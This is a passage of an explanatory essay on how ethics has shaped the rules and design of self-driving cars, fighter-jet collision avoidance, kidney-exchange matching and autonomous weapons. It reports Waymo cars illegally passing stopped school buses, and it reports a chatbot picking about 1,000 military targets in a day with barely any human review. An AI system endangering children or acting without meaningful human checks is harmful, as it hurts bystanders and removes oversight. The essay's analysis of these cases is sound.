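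Nida-Rümelin addressed the Commission on dilemma situations in January 2017, and the footnote to its discussion of numbers cites an article he wrote with Hevelke and another by the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher and a co-author. The BMVI report also cites Lin on whether a programmer may make a life-or-death decision for someone else. So the documents connect recent philosophy most firmly to a question on which the Commission failed to agree and parliament passed no rule. The report gives hardly any argument of its own for the ban on personal features, which did become law.

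Philosophers can still claim two kinds of influence. They helped make crash decisions a public issue, and the Commission began its discussion of dilemmas by noting that "academics devote much time" to them. Without that debate, a ministry might have licensed driverless cars with no rule on crash decisions and left the courts to apply the constitution later. The second influence is much older. The constitutional principle that the state may not use a person as a mere instrument owes a great deal to Kant, so a philosopher's conclusion did reach the software, about two centuries after he wrote. Neither influence supports the claim that recent work on self-driving cars discovered the answer.

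The EU step is different because most member states do not share Germany's constitutional doctrine. Scholars in Austria, for instance, disagree about whether saving the greater number violates human dignity. The near-identical wording suggests the drafters borrowed the German rule. They also had ethical advice available from 14 independent experts, whom the EU had convened under Bonnefon, one of the creators of the Moral Machine. The experts' report, the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), makes recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility.

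The group declined to prescribe an answer for every dilemma. It pointed out that a car may be unable to tell when ordinary risk reduction has become a dilemma that calls for a special rule. It preferred general principles for distributing risk and wanted the public to help develop them. It also recommended correcting inequalities in road users' vulnerability, and point 2.1.2 of the 2022 regulation is in line with this. But the regulation's recitals, the paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons, mention neither the group nor ethics. The regulation may have drawn on the group's recommendation, or it may reflect the older road-safety practice of giving pedestrians and cyclists special protection.

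### The careful and competent driver

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no rule on dilemma situations. It sets a general safety standard and leaves the details to a later statement of safety principles. Ministers must frame those principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and so that roads are safer with the vehicles than without them. The comparison with a careful and competent driver comes from criminal law, where careless driving means driving below the standard expected of such a driver.

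This comparison is stricter than one with the average driver. Suppose people have 100 serious crashes in 100 million kilometres, and drivers who are drunk, speeding or on the phone cover a tenth of that distance but are involved in 40 of the crashes. The remaining drivers have 60 crashes in 90 million kilometres, or about 67 per 100 million. An automated system with 80 per 100 million would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one. The Ethics Commission had required only that automated systems be expected to cause less harm than human driving.

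The standard still does not settle how to divide the benefits. A developer could have the car use its quicker reactions only to pass the parked van faster, and it would still be as safe as the careful driver. The roads could also become safer overall while the risk to pedestrians rose slightly.

The Act does settle much of the question of who is responsible for a crash. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The "user-in-charge", who sits at the controls while the system drives, cannot be prosecuted for most driving offences but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over after a proper warning. If there is no user-in-charge in the vehicle, a licensed operator oversees the journey. Under an earlier act, from 2018, the insurer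 pays an injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Germany divides responsibility differently. Under section 1a, a person who switches on an automated function is still legally the driver, even when allowed to look away from the road. For cars without a driver, the act assigns duties to the manufacturer, the registered keeper and a "technical supervisor", who can deactivate the car remotely. If such a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose manoeuvres to the supervisor, who decides whether to allow one. D'Amato and colleagues would let the software decide whether a double-parked van is an obstruction it may pass.

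The safety principles will determine how much of the ethical debate enters British law. In June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what they should contain, and it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The Act allows ministers to add a ban on weighing personal features but does not require it.

### The United Nations regulations

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among their supporters. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement through which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement, which the United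 States has joined.

No. 185 is still a draft, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation is not directly binding. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to begin its own national process for adopting all or part of it, and to give the forum written reasons if it cannot.

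Both texts depend on what manufacturers can demonstrate about their own safety work. According to the session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that runs the forum, the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the company's safety management, its "safety case" (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft Global Technical Regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. An approval authority will therefore judge a company's reasons for its braking threshold without a prescribed figure for comparison.

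The UN texts also use a competent and careful human driver as their benchmark. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this driver as a "general concept" and requires each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept, taking national differences into account. A company might model a reference driver's reactions and compare its system with that model, or define good driving behaviour directly. The proposal favours neither approach. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, so manufacturers could have to apply the standard for some weeks before they have the official explanation.

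When a crash cannot be avoided, the draft Global Technical Regulation, as quoted by Sidley, requires that the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". That sentence alone does not determine whose injuries count for more, so a manufacturer could claim that a car that chose whom to hit by age satisfied it. None of the six headings in NHTSA's summary of the draft concerns dilemma situations, though a one-sentence ban like the EU's could fit under general driving requirements. If the final texts contain no such ban and the EU does not keep its 2022 regulation alongside No. 185, a car that another country had approved under the UN rules could reach European roads without anyone having checked how it weighs one person's safety against another's.

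## Do carmakers use this work, and has it made roads safer?

Regulators still leave most decisions about speed and braking to manufacturers, so it is mostly the companies that decide whether philosophers' arguments affect how their cars drive. Outsiders can judge the companies only by what they publish, how their cars behave and how often those cars crash.

### What companies write about ethics

Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, compared academic and company writing on the subject. They reviewed 238 academic articles, 195 of them theoretical. They also collected 86 business and technical reports from 29 of the 66 companies that had a permit to test self-driving cars in California in June 2020. They searched these reports for 21 ethical issues, first by reading them and then with a software search for related keywords.

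More than half of the articles mention the trolley problem, but none of the company reports describes a car that has to choose between victims. More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue. None addressed the category "fairness, non-discrimination, justice", although much of the philosophical work concerns how to divide risk fairly. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a company that promises to protect cyclists is taking a position on how to divide risk, even if it doesn't mention fairness or justice.

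Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest to discussing a dilemma. It wrote that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of humans before that of its cargo, which hardly anyone would dispute. Other companies discussed hidden pedestrians. Mobileye wrote that a car should choose its speed so that it would not hit a child who emerged from behind a parked car. General Motors described software that marks areas it cannot see as unknown and drives accordingly. Himmelreich had urged philosophers to study this kind of everyday choice, but a driving instructor would recommend much the same caution.

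Martinho and colleagues concluded that companies seem to prefer designs with the lowest risk of liability. Intel, Mobileye's owner, wrote that a car using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast". But avoiding blame and minimising harm can require different behaviour. Martinho and colleagues describe an argument that if a car steers towards one person to spare several, its maker could face punitive damages for targeting that person. A car that only tries to avoid a collision exposes its maker to the least liability, even if it fails and hits the whole group. A company could therefore adopt Lawlor's rule against swerving into a third person without having read Lawlor, so the behaviour of its cars would not be evidence that it had used his work.

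Companies write these reports for investors, customers and regulators, and a lawyer would probably delete any sentence about whom a car would hit. The reports are therefore weak evidence of what engineers discuss in private. Martinho and colleagues recommend interviewing employees and placing researchers inside companies for long periods. There is some evidence of contact between researchers and companies, including Hölzer's post at Mercedes-Benz and Gerdes's work on Ford's policy of always following the law. In *AI4people*, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues make recommendations to the industry on subjects from human oversight to fairness, but this does not show that companies have followed them.

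### How Waymo judges its own cars

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs the largest driverless taxi service with public mileage figures. Before releasing a version of its software, it prepares a safety case that must establish the "absence of unreasonable risk". Engineers can estimate a risk, but deciding whether it is unreasonable also requires a view about who bears it and what they get in return.

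Waymo says its collision avoidance tests compare the software with an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger, which is close to Britain's careful and competent driver standard. The choice of benchmark is an ethical decision. This one covers how well the car responds once a conflict has begun, but much of a pedestrian's risk depends on how fast the car was going before that.

### A standard for cars that do not yet exist

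In July 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)*, a standard on ethics for designers of self-driving cars. It applies only to Level 5 vehicles, which can drive themselves in all conditions. No such vehicle exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they drive themselves only under certain conditions.

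ISO's method comes largely from Kant. A designer writes each rule of behaviour as a maxim with an action, a condition and a purpose, and puts it through eight checks. One check is whether the maxim works only because other people do not follow it. Cutting into a queue fails this check because it relies on everyone else waiting their turn. Another is whether a driver would still accept the maxim after changing places with the people it affects.

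Some of the resulting guidance covers behaviour that crash statistics would miss. A car should not brake in a way that makes pedestrians feel unsafe, which would rule out stopping abruptly at the last moment even if the car hit no one. It also should not creep towards someone on a crossing.

For unavoidable collisions, ISO recommends that cars put human life before property and ignore age, gender and physical or mental condition. If one group is clearly larger, the car should spare it, a point on which the German Ethics Commission could not agree. If the groups are about the same size, the car should protect whoever it detected first. Because sensors tend to detect larger and better-lit people sooner, this seemingly impartial rule could put a small child in dark clothes at a disadvantage.

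ISO's guidance on protecting other road users also contradicts itself. It recommends that a car limit harm to them even if this means breaking traffic law, but it bases this on a maxim that it interprets as forbidding unlawful acts. One of the eight checks is for contradictions between maxims, and a philosopher reviewing the draft would probably have noticed this one.

Carmakers' standards have taken up this work in a narrow sense, since Kant's test appears in an international ISO standard. But the standard requires no particular outcomes and lets companies certify themselves, so a manufacturer could comply with it and still choose almost any braking threshold. Some of its guidance is also unlikely to appeal to a taxi company, such as the advice to avoid unnecessary journeys, which ISO derives from the maxim "One must act as if one does not exist".

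### Crash rates with and without drivers

The main peer-reviewed evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) of driverless travel with police records of human driving, for eleven types of crash. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections and 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians than human drivers did.

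Waymo has since used the same method on 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres), up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. The table gives injury crashes for some of the main crash types, whoever was at fault.

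| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The estimate for human drivers depends on several assumptions. Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles. The estimate also covers all drivers, including drunk ones. If careless drivers have 40 per cent of the crashes while driving a tenth of the distance, as in the example for the British standard, excluding them and dropping the correction would lower the human rate to about 1.7. Waymo's rate would still be about 60 per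 cent lower, so neither the correction nor the inclusion of careless drivers explains most of the difference.

Rear-end crashes have the smallest reduction in the table and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Needless braking may have caused some of them, but the totals do not show whether the Waymo car was in front or behind. Judging whether Waymo has set its braking threshold too low would require that information and a record of what the car was braking for.

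The IIHS study is independent of Waymo and covers an earlier period, 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes that a human driver would not have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had over that distance. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for humans. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Both figures can be correct, because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property and its data end before much of Waymo's driving.

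*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than all human-driven cars. Compared with only recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of the cars that people drive accounts for very little of the gap.

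These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. They do not cover snow or freeways, and they apply to only one company. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen.

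### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights so that children can cross the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo car in Georgia that had stopped for such a bus and then driven around it. NHTSA said the car passed close to students who were getting off while the bus's stop arm was still extended. Because the car had stopped, this was probably a failure of planning more than of sensing.

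Waymo updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the fault as cars setting off again before a school bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. It also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles. This suggests that a rule about keeping out of the way may have interfered with a rule about staying stopped, though the report may mention those features for another reason.

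The update did not solve the problem. The NTSB is investigating incidents involving school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate, and found that most incidents had happened after Waymo said every car had the new software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). At the end of that month, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

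Waymo's cars clearly should have waited for school buses, but it was harder to decide what to do while the fix remained unproven. Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts, and the company declined because it believed the software was good enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's figures imply about three more injury crashes for every million miles that human drivers took over from its cars. A utilitarian could therefore defend keeping the cars running, but suspending the service for a few hours each school day would have affected far fewer than a million miles. The law also specifically protects children at bus stops from the risk they faced. The Texas request looks reasonable whether one gives priority to total injuries or to that legal protection.

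### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, during school drop-off, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old crossing a street in a Santa Monica school zone. According to NHTSA, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. The car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before the impact, according to Waymo figures in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports that investigators have found no evidence that the car was speeding.

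This closely resembles the hidden crossing example. If the car took half a second to react and then braked at 7 m/s², the child came into view about 7.4 metres ahead. Under the same assumptions, different speeds would have had these outcomes.

| Speed before braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 40 km/h | Hits the child at about 36 km/h |
| 27 km/h | Hits the child at just under 10 km/h |
| 24 km/h | Stops in time |
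| 27 km/h, with a human's reaction time of 1.5 seconds | Hits the child at 27 km/h, before braking starts |

The car did much better than a human driver would have at the same speed. But a person who saw children, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might have driven more slowly. Waymo's software also had to set a speed, and driving 3 km/h slower would probably have been enough to avoid the collision. The NTSB is still examining how automated systems anticipate sudden movements by pedestrians, and its findings could be more useful than the impact speed for judging the ethics of the design.

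### Ethics or engineering?

More than half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided were collisions at intersections or crashes involving a single vehicle. A car avoids most of these by seeing well, obeying signals and never being drunk or tired, and no school of moral philosophy objects to that. Work on ethics is most likely to have helped with crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which make up about a fifth of those avoided. A designer who worried about imposing risk on people outside the car might have it leave more room and slow down earlier. But better sensors and a company's fear of lawsuits would also reduce these crashes.

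To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare cars with identical sensors and software except for one ethical setting, such as the weight given to a pedestrian's risk. The company could assign the settings to journeys at random. But injuries are now rare. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271 million miles. A trial with a good chance of detecting a setting that halved this rate would need about 3.8 billion miles, roughly 14 times as far as the cars have driven in total. It would be more practical to measure things that happen every day, such as how fast the cars pass parked vehicles and how much room they leave cyclists, or to replay recorded encounters in simulation with each setting and compare the impact speeds.

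Even a clear result would show only that the setting saved lives. Crediting philosophers would also require design records showing why the company chose it, since an engineer could reach the same setting from crash data or legal advice. The companies hold those records, which is another reason for the interviews that Martinho and colleagues proposed.

Fairness may be easier to study than the total number of crashes. Waymo publishes its mileage for each part of a city and identifies the crashes it counts, so independent researchers could compare richer and poorer neighbourhoods. This would test Himmelreich's worry that manufacturers have a financial reason to make their cars drive more carefully where residents earn more. About 180 injury crashes across five metropolitan areas are probably too few for a firm answer, but they would be enough to show a very large difference.

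## Has ethics shaped other safety-critical machines?

Carmakers keep most of their design records private, so it is hard to tell what philosophers have contributed to self-driving cars. Other machines that make dangerous decisions can serve as a comparison. Philosophers seem to have had no part in the system that stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. One philosopher helped design an experiment on matching patients with kidney donors, and several have shaped the international debate about autonomous weapons.

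### Keeping fighter jets off the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they lose track of which way is up, concentrate too long on a target or black out in a tight turn. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, reports 34 such accidents involving US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes control of a jet if the pilot has not reacted to an impending collision with the ground. It uses the jet's GPS position and a digital terrain map to repeatedly calculate the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that path would only just clear the ground, the software flies it and then returns control to the pilot.

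The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, avoid collisions. "Do no harm" means that the system must not make flying more dangerous. According to the FAA VAIL project, the system therefore switches itself off if, for example, it cannot verify its sensor readings of the jet's orientation, because a wrong reading could make it fly the jet into the ground. It also must not interfere with normal manoeuvres such as strafing (firing at ground targets from low altitude), as a test engineer explains in Airforce Technology.

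It may seem strange to rank avoiding collisions last in a collision avoidance system, but the ranking determines when the system acts. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second. It needs a second to roll upright, during which it drops 125 metres, and then pulls up with a net acceleration of 39 m/s². The height it loses is

250 × 1 × sin 30° + 250² × (1 − cos 30°)/39

or about 340 metres. A system that cared only about collisions would leave a generous margin and might take over at 500 metres. But a pilot attacking a ground target might intend to pull out at 400 metres, and the system would then interrupt every such attack. If it waits until 340 metres, it leaves that pilot alone and still saves one who has blacked out. In practice the designers need some margin for errors in the map and the jet's position, and every metre they add makes needless recoveries more likely.

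Waiting also nearly removes the uncertainty that makes it difficult for cars to decide whether to brake. A pilot who has not begun to pull up at 340 metres will almost certainly crash, so the chance that intervention is necessary is close to 1. The mountain does not move, and a last-moment recovery works as well as an earlier one. A car that waited until a collision was certain would usually be too late to prevent it.

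The ranking can't be absolute, because a system that never acted would never impede anyone. The designers had to treat the higher requirements as constraints with some tolerance, and then save as many aircraft as possible within them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why preventing nuisances matters more than recovering the aircraft, and describes how the designers developed criteria for a nuisance using a recovery system that pilots activated themselves.

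A utilitarian could defend the same ranking. The US Air Force Research Laboratory estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this kind. If needless recoveries led one pilot in five to switch it off, it would prevent only about 78 per cent. A system that acted later and could prevent only 90 per cent would save more lives if every pilot left it on.

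AFRL credits the system, in an undated count, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It may have prevented fewer than 12 deaths, because some pilots eject. At the earlier rate of 24 deaths in 34 accidents, 11 crashes would have killed about eight people, though the rate may be higher among the pilots who need the system most. The Air Force began using it on the F-35 in 2019, and the F-35 programme's managers expect it to prevent more than 26 collisions over the life of the fleet, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

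No philosopher appears to have taken part. Fabara describes a partnership between the Department of Defense, NASA and Lockheed Martin that had lasted more than 25 years by 2012. The partners' ranking puts a principle familiar from medical ethics into software, and they did not need a specialist to think of it. They also had an easier moral problem than carmakers do. A pilot bears most of the risk both when the system acts needlessly and when it fails to act, so the Air Force hardly had to ask whose safety should count for more. A car that brakes needlessly endangers different people from one that fails to brake.

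### Choosing who receives a kidney

That question can't be avoided when there are fewer donated kidneys than patients. Many people with kidney failure know someone who would give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange arranges swaps in which each donor gives to a stranger and each patient receives a kidney in return.

Matching software represents each patient and donor as one point, and draws an arrow from one pair to another if the donor in the first could give to the patient in the second. A loop of arrows is a possible set of transplants. Exchanges usually limit loops to two, three or four pairs, because surgeons carry out all the transplants in a loop at the same time so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A donor who has no patient in mind can also start a chain. The software chooses the loops and chains that maximise

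Σ w(c) · x(c)

where x(c) is 1 if the software chooses loop or chain c and 0 if it does not, and w(c) is the total weight of its transplants. No pair may appear in more than one chosen loop or chain. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the software finds the largest possible number of transplants. With loops of three or more pairs, nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, which is why several countries use algorithms from AI research.

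Sometimes two possible sets of kidney swaps would help the same number of patients. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other patients each have type B and a donor with type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others, and the one left out gets no kidney. Standard software chooses between them arbitrarily, depending on how it searches.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's moral judgements to break such ties. The team included computer scientists and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. They first asked 100 people online to name four patient features that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was mentioned 80 times as a feature to consider and 10 times as one not to consider. The counts were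 53 and 5 for habits that affect health, such as drinking, and 44 and 9 for general health. The researchers kept these three features. The result for age is probably too high, because the instructions used age as an example.

They then described eight imaginary patients and asked another 289 people to choose who should receive a kidney in each of the 28 possible pairings. This gave 8,092 choices.

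| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | None | 24% | 0.011 |
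| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank competitors from match results. If two patients have scores p and q, the model estimates that someone will choose the first with probability p/(p + q). For the top two patients this is 1/1.236, or 81 per cent. That does not mean people think saving the first is four times as important, because someone with a very slight preference for the first patient would choose that patient every time.

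The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, ignoring the scores. It then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that treat that many. The researchers used the scores only to break ties because their survey had never asked people to choose between, for example, two patients with high scores and three with low ones. Maximising the number of patients treated is also a moral choice. In one of their examples, to treat two patients, the software must leave out another with type O blood, who is hard to match, regardless of anyone's age or habits.

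Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times with each algorithm. Both matched about 62 per cent of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched all eight kinds of patient at similar rates, while the adapted one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. Almost all the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. Other pairs were usually matched under either algorithm.

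The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. In principle this can change a decision. Suppose the software can save either the patients with the highest and lowest scores or the two ranked second and third. The original scores favour the first pair by 1.003 to 0.339, while the evenly spaced ones favour the second by 1.997 to 1.993. Yet both sets of scores led to almost the same matches in the simulations, so people who agreed on the order would rarely need to agree on how much each difference matters. In a car's cost function, however, changing the size of a weight can change whom the car endangers.

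Philosophers can mostly contribute method here, such as letting people rule out irrelevant features before anyone collects preferences. The moral content came from the public, and parts of it are open to dispute. Respondents penalised heavy drinking more than a history of cancer, though illness and circumstance affect how much people drink. They also strongly favoured the young, which the German Ethics Commission refused to allow in cars. The case for considering age is stronger for transplants, since a younger patient may gain more years, but the survey did not ask whether respondents had this reason in mind. Someone who wanted patients to have equal chances could break ties by lottery.

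The team did not recommend using its scores in a real exchange. It wanted doctors, patients and donors to take part, and noted that the online respondents might not represent the public. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, a follow-up from the same year, uses the Duke team's survey data to draw different weights from the range of people's views instead of using one average. Both remain simulations, with no real-world use to report. But real exchanges also need weights, and Freedman and colleagues found that committees often set them in an opaque, ad hoc way.

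### Who answers for an autonomous weapon?

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Philosophers have influenced the debate over these weapons more than the other two debates, starting with an argument about blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so nobody meets these conditions if it then causes harm. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept this gap.

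Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately attacks soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and considered whether to blame its programmers, the commander, or the machine itself. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and the more autonomous it is, the less they determine its choices. The commander ordered the mission but not the atrocity. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

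Commanders bear some responsibility for an autonomous weapon's unlawful attacks because they choose to use a weapon that they know is unpredictable. If a weapon attacks surrendering soldiers once in every 1,000 missions, a commander who knows this and orders 1,000 missions should expect one unlawful attack and is responsible for taking that risk. But a war crime usually requires intent, or something close to it, and the commander did not want the attack to happen. The law can narrow this gap by making someone liable in advance, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does with the company behind a self-driving car. This ensures that someone pays for the harm, though whoever pays may not be to blame.

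If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban based on Sparrow's conclusion would preserve accountability but lead to more civilian deaths. Anyone who supports a ban on these grounds has to argue that accountability justifies those deaths, or that armies would use the weapons in ways that killed more people overall.

### Two conditions for human control

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 without an agreed definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition with two conditions, drawing on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

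- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands its abilities and effects and recognises their own responsibility for them.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley within the next hour. If the drone recognises only the shape of a tank, it will also fire on a crew that is surrendering, so it fails the tracking condition. If the commander wrongly believes that the drone can recognise a surrender, and its engineers never expected anyone to use it this way, it also fails the tracing condition.

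Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, and such approval would not be enough. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military used a chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran, or one every 86 seconds. A single officer who approved them all at that pace would formally have been in control but could hardly have checked any of them.

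Auto GCAS meets both conditions fairly well, even though it can act while the pilot is unconscious. It responds to the pilot's reasons, including the reason to fly low during an attack, and its designers and users know when it will act. The Uber car in Tempe met both conditions less well, because its designers had not considered jaywalkers and its operator was not watching the road. The framework for scoring a car's possible paths by how well they fit people's reasons is an attempt to apply the tracking condition in experimental driving software.

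The conditions do not specify how well a system must track reasons. A drone might recognise 95 per cent of surrenders, and a frightened soldier might do no better. Whoever licenses the drone must still choose an acceptable recognition rate, just as a car's designer must choose a braking threshold.

### The phrase at the United Nations

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first mandate for expert meetings to 2013. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sparrow co-founded in 2009, joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which lobbied the delegates. In 2019 the parties to the treaty endorsed the principle that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because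 accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This principle is close to what Sparrow wanted to protect, though a military lawyer would have derived it from the laws of war, which bind states and people.

The phrase "meaningful human control" fared less well. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from its own 2012 policy. By March 2026 the draft under discussion called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters story in ThePrint, combining the American "judgment" with the "control" that the other side wanted. Campaigners kept using the original phrase. Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' functional understanding of a weapon is a key part of that control. The second point resembles the tracing condition, but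 there is little sign that delegates negotiated over the philosophers' conditions themselves.

Critics of the phrase object that governments can sign a text requiring human control without agreeing on what that means. One government might think that the commander in the valley exercises control by choosing the type of target, the place and the time. Another might insist that a person approve each strike. The draft in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) dealt with part of this problem by stating that a weapon can still count as autonomous when a person has set the parameters of its targets. It did not thereby settle whether using such a weapon is acceptable.

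Vague terms are sometimes acceptable. British courts have applied the "careful and competent driver" standard in many cases without fully defining it. But no court regularly hears cases about autonomous weapons, so the meaning of human control depends much more on the text that governments negotiate.

The final negotiations supported the critics' worry. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted, by consensus, a report that included a definition of the weapons. According to anonymous sources that Yu relays, US and Russian diplomats had spent the last 15 hours removing specific duties from the text, including requirements that humans review AI-selected targets before an attack and that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The Pentagon's 2023 guidelines contained similar provisions, so the US probably objected more to accepting them internationally than to their content.

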